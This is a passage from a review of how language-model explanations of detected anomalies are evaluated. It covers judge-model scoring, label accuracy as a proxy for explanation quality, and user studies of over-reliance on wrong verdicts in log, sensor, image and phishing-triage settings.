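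In tests by Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 93.8% with labels alone to 90.1% with formal logic, mostly because one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three models fell by less than one point. Qwen's formal explanations scored 1.06 out of 5 for coverage, so it probably struggled with the notation. Plain-language explanations lowered average accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The researchers conclude that explaining is harder than predicting, which is broader than their data support.

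The experiment also shows that accuracy and explanation quality do not always improve together when the system changes. Giving the models five labelled pictures per class instead of one raised accuracy by 7 points and the score for distinguishing features by 0.26, but did not affect coverage or specificity. Switching from plain language to if–then rules raised specificity from 3.7 to 4.1 and distinguishing features from 3.7 to 3.9, while accuracy fell by about one point. Accuracy was therefore only a partial guide to explanation quality when the models received more evidence, and was misleading when the instructions changed, as we would expect from Prentice's condition for surrogates.

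### Scoring explanations only for real anomalies

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models detect and explain anomalies in smart homes, such as a heater and an air conditioner running at the same time. Some anomalies are visible in a snapshot of the home, while others appear only in a sequence of events. For 100 anomalies of each kind, GPT-5 mini scored the model's explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a human-written account of the cause. Zou and colleagues count an explanation as valid if it scores 4 or more.

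The table shows the two models with the most valid explanations for snapshots. Most of the others stayed below 70%.

| Model | Anomalies detected | False alarms on normal snapshots | F1 | Location score | Valid explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 85% | 30% | 79% | 0.49 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 86% | 47% | 74% | 0.40 | 72% |

The location score is the number of devices the model correctly identifies as responsible, divided by the number that appear in either the model's list or the true list. If the heater and air conditioner are responsible and the model lists them along with the thermostat and a window, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. An explanation can therefore get the cause right and still have a mediocre location score.

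The 74% for Gemini 3 leaves out explanations of false alarms, which describe faults that don't exist. At its detection rates, Gemini 3 would correctly report 852 of 1,000 anomalous snapshots and raise false alarms on 297 of 1,000 normal ones. If the 74% covers all anomalies and counts missed ones as invalid, 740 of these 1,149 reports (64%) have a valid explanation. If it covers only detected anomalies, about 630 (55%) do. In a real home, where anomalies are rare, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the reports.

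For sequences of events, the label score is a weak sign of ability. Gemini 2.5 had the highest F1, 67.6%, but a program that always answered "anomalous" would score 66.7% on this balanced set. The highest average mark for explanations of sequences was 3.19, below the 4 that Zou and colleagues require.

Scoring only some explanations can also distort comparisons between models. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on searching computer logs for signs of an intruder. A judge model scored each explanation from 1 to 5 against a description of what the attacker had done, but only if the tested model had correctly detected an attack. The table covers lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to another. The counts come from a compact log format, the only one available for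 every attack.

| Model | Attacks found, out of 24 | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 5.0 |

GPT-5 found two of the 24 attacks and has a perfect average because it explained both well. The other 22 do not affect its score. A model that reports only obvious attacks usually has easier explanations to write. Suppose two models explain attacks equally well, earning 5 for each obvious attack and 3 for each subtle one. If there are five attacks of each kind, the model that reports only the obvious ones averages 5, while the one that reports all ten averages 4. A fairer comparison would score only the attacks that both models found and report separately how many each one missed.

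The selection also makes it impossible to test whether a correct verdict is a sign of a good explanation, because that test needs scores for explanations of wrong verdicts too. Anand and colleagues did read the explanations of 19 false alarms that at least four models had raised. In 18 of them, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's "most damning evidence" was a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which the benchmark treats as harmless. The task was in the log, so the explanation would have passed a check for invented evidence. Anand and colleagues concede that other security teams might well treat the activity in four of the 19 cases as suspicious, so it is debatable whether those four were false alarms.

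### Causes that the evidence does not support

An audit using personal sensing data shows how an explanation can go wrong even when the model is given the right label. In *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three models that a student had slept less, moved less or felt worse than usual one day. They gave the models up to three days of data, such as sleep, activity, phone use and questionnaire answers, and asked them to explain the change. Because the models didn't have to detect the anomaly, any fault lay in the explanation.

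Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 16 yes-or-no questions about whether each of 14,922 explanations went beyond the evidence. The table shows the average share of "yes" answers in each group of questions when the models had few restrictions. The ranges cover three datasets.

| Form of overreach | Share of questions answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Unsupported cause | 30–39% |
| Too much confidence | 23–26% |
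| Unsupported diagnosis or state of mind | 17–22% |
| Missing data ignored or filled in | 2–4% |
| Events in the wrong order or at the wrong time | almost none |

Models often described the anomaly correctly and then added a cause, such as stress or fatigue, that the data did not establish. Checking the stated sleep times would find no error in these explanations. The student may have been stressed, but the datasets do not record the true causes. The audit therefore measures whether the evidence supports a causal claim, not whether the claim is true.

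More data did not reliably reduce the problem. Zhu and colleagues explained the same days using up to three levels of detail, the richest including deadlines or locations. In one dataset, the overall share of "yes" answers stayed at about 17% at every level. In the other two, it fell from about 16% to 13% and from about 17% to 10%. Additional details can settle a question, but they can also suggest new explanations without confirming them. For example, an assignment deadline makes "exam stress" a plausible cause of lost sleep but doesn't show that stress caused it.

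Instructions to stay within the evidence and acknowledge gaps helped more, but unevenly, cutting the overall share from about 21% to 8% for GPT-5 nano and from 15% to 13% for Qwen2.5-7B. Cautious wording is not enough, since "may reflect stress" still introduces a cause without evidence. The less restricted prompt had asked what may have caused the anomaly, which probably led to some of the overreach.

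The judge's accuracy is unknown. Two co-authors graded 100 of the explanations and agreed with each other in 75% of cases on whether there was any overreach, but Zhu and colleagues do not compare these grades with the judge's.

### When judge models can be trusted

Wang and colleagues cite *O-VAD* (Yuan, Long and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that a GPT-4o judge rewards fluent explanations that are factually wrong. *O-VAD* describes a system that tracks objects in factory videos and writes reports on anomalies, such as a toothpaste tube that leaks when pressed. Yuan and colleagues use a judge model themselves, but for the narrower task of deciding whether the anomaly type in a report means the same as the true type.

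*TSQueryBench* reports more favourable results. It contains 500 artificial time series, each with a question and three explanations: one correct, one with wrong numbers and one with a false account of the pattern. Six models wrote their own explanations, picked the best of the three provided, and graded individual explanations as correct, partly correct or incorrect.

| Model | Wrote a correct explanation | Picked the correct one of three | Graded a single explanation correctly |
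|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 38% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36% | 67% | 67% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 30% | 74% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 13% | 56% | 47% |

Every model scored higher at picking and grading than at writing, but a random guess would be right about a third of the time in the last two columns and almost never in the first. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B graded single explanations only about as well as chance, even though they scored higher at grading than at writing. Several of these models are small or old, and current ones may do better at all three tasks.

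The two findings are compatible if a judge's reliability depends on what it can check. In *TSQueryBench*, the judge has the complete series and can verify every number. The experts' ratings of product photographs also suggest that access to the facts makes a judge more reliable. Qwen3-VL-30B's correlation with the first expert rose from 0.86 to 0.95 when the model received the true verdict and location in words as well as on the photograph. The correlation was still 0.94 when the model received only the words, so the stated facts were more useful to it than the picture. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no such facts, reached only 0.52, though its one-line instruction may also have lowered the correlation.

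The wording of the wrong explanations may also matter. *TSQueryBench* generates all three explanations by rule, which probably makes them similar in style, so a preference for fluent prose would have little effect on a judge's score. In practice, explanations differ in style as well as accuracy, so a judge could do well on the benchmark and still choose a fluent but wrong explanation over a clumsy but correct one.

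Precise criteria help too. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the overall quality of explanations instead of following the experts' criteria, its correlation with the first expert's correctness ratings fell from 0.97 to 0.91. Judges also differ from one another. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues gave the same explanations and pictures to a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, whose scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.54 for distinguishing features, 0.34 for the absence of invented features and 0.17 for correct counts.

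A judge that knows the correct label, like the one in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, may score explanations more harshly when the diagnosis is wrong, which would bias a test of label accuracy as a proxy for explanation quality. For the slow web shop, researchers could instead give the judge the query timings and remove the diagnosis from both its instructions and the explanation. They could write fluent and clumsy versions of each explanation, with either the right or the wrong timings. A reliable judge would score the clumsy version with the right timings higher on factual correctness than the fluent version with the wrong ones.

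## Studies of whether explanations help people

Checking whether an explanation is true does not show whether people can use it. Researchers have measured usefulness by asking people to rate explanations, testing whether readers catch wrong diagnoses, and timing or grading the work people do with the explanations. These measures can give conflicting results because people may like an explanation that misleads them.

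### Ratings from practitioners

Early studies relied on ratings. *Interpretable Online Log Analysis Using Large Language Models with Prompt Strategies* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested LogPrompt, a set of instructions for analysing computer logs with ChatGPT. Six practitioners with more than ten years' experience each rated 200 outputs from 1 to 5. Half explained the variable parts of log messages, and half explained why a message was normal or abnormal. The second half averaged 4.30 for usefulness and 4.54 for readability.

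Such an explanation earned a 5 for usefulness only if it significantly helped in ruling out false alarms and finding the root cause. But the raters never saw a false alarm, because Liu, Tao and colleagues excluded every log the model had misclassified. In their detection tests, about 75% of the log sequences LogPrompt flagged in one dataset and 71% in the other were false alarms. The ratings therefore don't cover the explanations that would accompany most of its alarms.

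The lowest-rated outputs show that an explanation can be true but unhelpful. One log message contained the code "sym 33", which the model explained as the name of an object called "sym 33". Liu, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly half of the low ratings to similar gaps in the model's specialist knowledge.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran a similar study of LLMAD, the GPT-4 system whose anomaly types they also scored. Five engineers with an average of three years' experience rated explanations of 100 anomalies. The explanations averaged 4.06 out of 5 for usefulness and 2.66 out of 3 for readability, compared with 3.58 and 2.57 for a simpler prompt that only asked the model to think step by step.

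All five engineers found the explanations from the full prompt more useful, but their average ratings of those explanations ranged from 3.75 to 4.45. Such scores are therefore better for comparing two systems than for judging one. But the full prompt also detected anomalies about 6% better, which may partly explain why the engineers preferred its explanations.

### Raters who can see the right answer

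A more recent study has the same problem, which is easier to examine there. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system in which four components look for different kinds of anomaly and a language model combines their findings into a report. Ten technically experienced evaluators compared SAGE with three other systems on 25 time series, without knowing which system produced which output. All four systems used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5, where "validity" means how well the data support the diagnosis.

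| System | Accuracy | Validity | Clarity | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.21 | 4.18 |
| LLMAD | 3.77 | 3.55 | 3.47 | 3.07 |
| TSAD-Agents | 2.89 | 2.92 | 2.95 | 2.51 |
| TAMA | 2.21 | 2.47 | 2.64 | 2.04 |

The evaluators saw both the true anomalous interval and the one the system had flagged. When a report confidently described the wrong stretch of data, they could see the mistake and would naturally call the report useless. An engineer on duty doesn't know the true interval and might find the same report very helpful until they discovered the error.

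The systems rank in the same order on all four criteria and on average F1 for detecting individual anomalous points (66, 46, 23 and 8). Evaluators saw the right answer, which could have produced much of this agreement, so it may not show that accuracy is a proxy for usefulness. Even clarity follows the same order, although a detection error does not make a text harder to read.

Accuracy does not fully explain the usefulness ratings. SAGE leads LLMAD by 0.40 points on accuracy but by 1.11 on usefulness, and one evaluator gave LLMAD an average of 4.00 for accuracy and 1.88 for usefulness. SAGE's reports include recommended follow-up checks, which may account for part of its lead on usefulness, since the top mark required insights that people could act on.

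Kang and colleagues caution that their study measures perceived quality, not verified causes or operational outcomes. They also note that their significance tests treat 250 pairs of ratings as independent, although the ratings came from only ten people and 25 series. Hiding the true interval from the raters would put them in a position closer to an engineer's. Giving every system the same interval to explain would separate the quality of the text from the quality of the detection.

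### Helpful explanations of wrong verdicts

Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025) collected 582 responses from 32 students and researchers for *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*. Participants saw product photographs with a program's verdict and explanation, but not the correct answer. They said whether the verdict looked correct (yes, no or unsure) and whether the explanation was helpful (yes, partly or no).

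Two of the programs, AnomalyGPT and Anomaly-OV, use language models to describe what is in the photograph. The third, ConVAD, estimates whether features such as "hole" or "uneven tone" are present, bases most of its verdicts on those estimates, and lists the features that counted most.

Stropeni and colleagues combined the two answers. If a participant found the explanation at least partly helpful, the response counts as "effective" when they judged the verdict correctly and "misleading" when they judged it wrongly. All other responses count as "useless", including those from participants who were unsure about the verdict.

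| Program | At least partly helpful | Effective | Misleading | Useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVAD | 84.2% | 73.5% | 3.1% | 23.5% |
| Anomaly-OV | 81.7% | 60.7% | 11.7% | 27.6% |
| AnomalyGPT | 55.8% | 33.2% | 18.4% | 48.4% |

Participants seemed to find explanations from ConVAD and Anomaly-OV about equally helpful. But when they found an explanation at least partly helpful and reached a judgement, they were wrong about 4% of the time with ConVAD and 16% with Anomaly-OV. Helpfulness ratings alone would not have revealed this difference, since a fluent description of a scratch may convince readers whether or not the scratch exists.

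These figures do not show that ConVAD's explanations are better at exposing errors. The misleading rate is a share of all responses, so it also depends on how often each program was wrong, and Stropeni and colleagues did not equalise the programs' error rates. If one program is wrong in 4 of 100 cases and its users accept all 4 errors, its misleading rate is 4%. If another is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and its users accept 10 of the errors, its misleading rate is 10%, even though its users caught half the errors and the first program's users caught none. A fairer measure would be the share of wrong verdicts that users caught.

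The formula also counts people who rejected a correct verdict, although Stropeni and colleagues describe "misleading" as convincing a user to trust a wrong one. Participants mostly saw different photographs for each program, and Anomaly-OV had no heatmaps. The study also had no group without explanations, so some people who gave "effective" responses may have been able to judge the verdict from the photograph alone.

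AnomalyGPT's results give reason for caution about two other measures. Its texts ranked first for factual correctness in Wang and colleagues' automatic check because they claimed so little, but participants here found 44% of them unhelpful. On one of the two sets of photographs, AnomalyGPT separated defective products from good ones slightly better than Anomaly-OV (0.97 against 0.94, where 0.5 is chance). But that score does not depend on where a program sets its cutoff for a defect, so AnomalyGPT may have given more wrong verdicts than Anomaly-OV in the study.

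### Analysts and a wrong "not malicious"

A controlled trial with working analysts measures over-reliance more directly. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as relying on a language model beyond its warranted capabilities, for instance by accepting its wrong answers. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), Bono, who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as suspicious.

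The trial randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each of which classified queues of 25 emails. The first group worked without the agent. The second saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open a short written rationale. The third received the emails in the agent's order but knew nothing about the agent.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a rationale written for a similar but harmless email. He made sure nothing in the rationale obviously conflicted with the malicious email. The table shows how often analysts' own answers matched the agent's verdict.

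| Agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the agent's output | Analysts without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", planted error | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Not malicious", planted error | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of the planted attacks, while those who did not see it missed 17%. For "malicious" verdicts, the differences between the groups could easily be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not simply approve the agent's "malicious" verdicts, though they were much more willing to accept its benign ones.

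The analysts had reason to accept those reassurances, because Bono had told them that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Each queue contained 20 such verdicts, of which 19 were right. At the rates in the table, an analyst with the agent would classify about 16.9 of these 20 emails correctly, and one without it about 13.2. The agent's help would be a net loss on these emails only if missing an attack were at least 14 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless email, which may well be true in security work.

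The trial cannot show how much of the effect came from the written rationale, because the same analysts saw both the rationale and the verdict. Adding a group that saw only the verdict would have isolated the rationale's effect. The planted rationales may also have been unusually hard to recognize as wrong, since a model that makes a real mistake may contradict the evidence or itself.

Anomaly diagnosis seems to lack studies that isolate the effect of a language model's explanations on over-reliance, so the best evidence comes from other tasks. In an experiment with 308 people answering difficult factual questions, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies.

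*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more favourable result on questions from the LSAT, a US law school admission test. The model alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its prediction scored 48.5%, while those who also read its explanation scored 72.5%. Readers of the explanations agreed with 89.2% of the model's correct predictions and correctly answered 47.5% of the questions it got wrong, both the highest rates of any group.

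The two results may differ because some explanations are easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of earlier research on this question, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reader can compare an argument about an LSAT question with the text on the page, but may have no way to check an unfamiliar fact. Diagnoses also vary in how easy they are to check. An engineer can check the sound explanation of the slow web shop by looking up two timings, but verifying an account of a fault that spread through 40 services might take as long as diagnosing the fault.

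### Speed and quality of work

Controlled studies that compare on-call engineers' repair times with and without written explanations are hard to find. The closest figures are for whole products, not explanations alone. Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, found that adoption of Microsoft Security Copilot was associated with a 30% shorter average time to resolve security incidents. The study was observational, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences prevent a firm causal conclusion.

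In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning access to Copilot. Administrators with access were about 35% more accurate and took 30% less time on tasks that included troubleshooting sign-ins and devices. Copilot can supply facts and answers as well as explanations, so neither study shows what the explanations contributed.

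For the phishing trial, Bono calculates that analysts who used the agent and skipped the emails it judged harmless would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as analysts without it. He attributes roughly 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations together. But with the shorter queue, nobody reviews the attacks that the agent misses. When analysts did review such emails, they caught 54% of the planted attacks, even though they saw the agent's false reassurance.

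*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of explanations. In its manufacturing experiment, workers inspected products in a task based on one at Siemens. All of them received the same quality scores from an AI program, but only some also received heatmaps of the suspected defects, and those workers performed better. The program was equally accurate for both groups, so label accuracy could not have predicted the difference. Heatmaps are not written explanations, but the same design would work for text.

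*Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study of root cause analysis at Westermo, a company that makes network equipment. GPT-5.4 wrote reports on two real failures from the company's nightly software tests, and six practitioners rated the reports and discussed them for about 80 minutes. They valued the quoted log entries most, because these gave them a place to start even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the model's account of its reasoning steps unnatural, and thought the reports could hide it at first.

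The practitioners also worried about plausible mistakes. If a report called something normal, one said, "you might not even think about looking there." Bono measured the same danger with false reassurances. Jansson and colleagues had no independently confirmed causes and did not time engineers working without the reports, so they cannot say whether the reports saved time or led anyone to a wrong diagnosis.

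Easily checked evidence may reduce the danger. *Log-Insight* (2026) describes a deployed system whose reports include statistics copied directly from its log analysis. In one report, for example, a machine's address appeared in 15.3% of error logs and in none of the logs from successful requests. Engineers can check such a figure against the raw logs in under 30 seconds, and they said this was the main reason they were willing to act on the reports. Copying the statistics also prevents the model from inventing them, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

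### When a correct label is enough

The practitioners at Westermo saw little value in reports on familiar failures. This points to the strongest argument for using label accuracy as a proxy for explanation quality, which is that an engineer may need only the name of a fault if it is routine and has a known fix.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers resolved incidents faster when a troubleshooting guide was available. Incidents with guides may also be easier to begin with, so the guides may not account for all of the difference. In one case, the guide immediately showed that an application's secret keys had expired. For a fault like this, a correct label is enough to identify the repair, and a paragraph on how expired keys cause failed requests would not change what the engineer does.

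A simple model shows how far the argument goes. Let *a* be label accuracy, *f* the time needed to apply the standard fix and see whether it worked, and *D* the time needed to diagnose the fault by hand. The engineer tries the fix that matches the label and, if it fails, diagnoses the fault and applies the right one. The average repair time is

*T* = *f* + (1 − *a*)(*D* + *f*)

If *f* is 5 minutes, *D* is 60 minutes and *a* is 0.8, the average time is 18 minutes, compared with 65 minutes without the model. Raising accuracy to 0.9 reduces the average to 11.5 minutes. At an accuracy of 0.8, an explanation that exposed every wrong label before the engineer tried the fix would save 5 minutes per wrong label, or (1 − *a*)*f* = 1 minute on average across all cases. Under these conditions, label accuracy largely determines how useful the system is.

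The conditions are that each label has one fix, a failed fix does no harm, and the engineer can quickly see whether the fix worked. The slow web shop may not meet the first condition, because delays on its two connections share a label but need different repairs. If the standard fix is to restore a database from an old copy, a wrong label could destroy data, and an explanation that exposed the mistake would be worth far more than a minute saved.

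A new fault has no standard fix, so the engineer has to investigate even if the label is correct. An explanation can shorten *D* by pointing to the right evidence or lengthen it by pointing to the wrong place. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an incident in which a model correctly named file upload as the affected component but blamed a vague problem with a "backend service, API, or database". The cause was a configuration change in the load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. This diagnosis would count as correct if only the component were scored, but an engineer who read it would not know which change to reverse.

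The engineer may also not realise that a fault is new, because a model with a fixed list of categories can label it as a known one. Following the usual guide for the known fault might then lead the engineer to do a restart that clears the symptom for a few hours without fixing the cause.
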